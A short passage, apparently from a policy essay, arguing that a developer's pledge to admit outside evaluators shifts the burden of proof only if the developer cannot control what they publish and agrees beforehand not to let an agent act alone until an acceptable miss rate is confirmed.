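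A developer who commits to admitting outside evaluators improves the evidence. But the burden of proof does not move if the developer keeps the right to decide what the evaluators publish, or to release the agent whatever they find. To move it, the developer would have to agree beforehand that the agent will not act alone until the evaluator has confirmed an acceptable miss rate.
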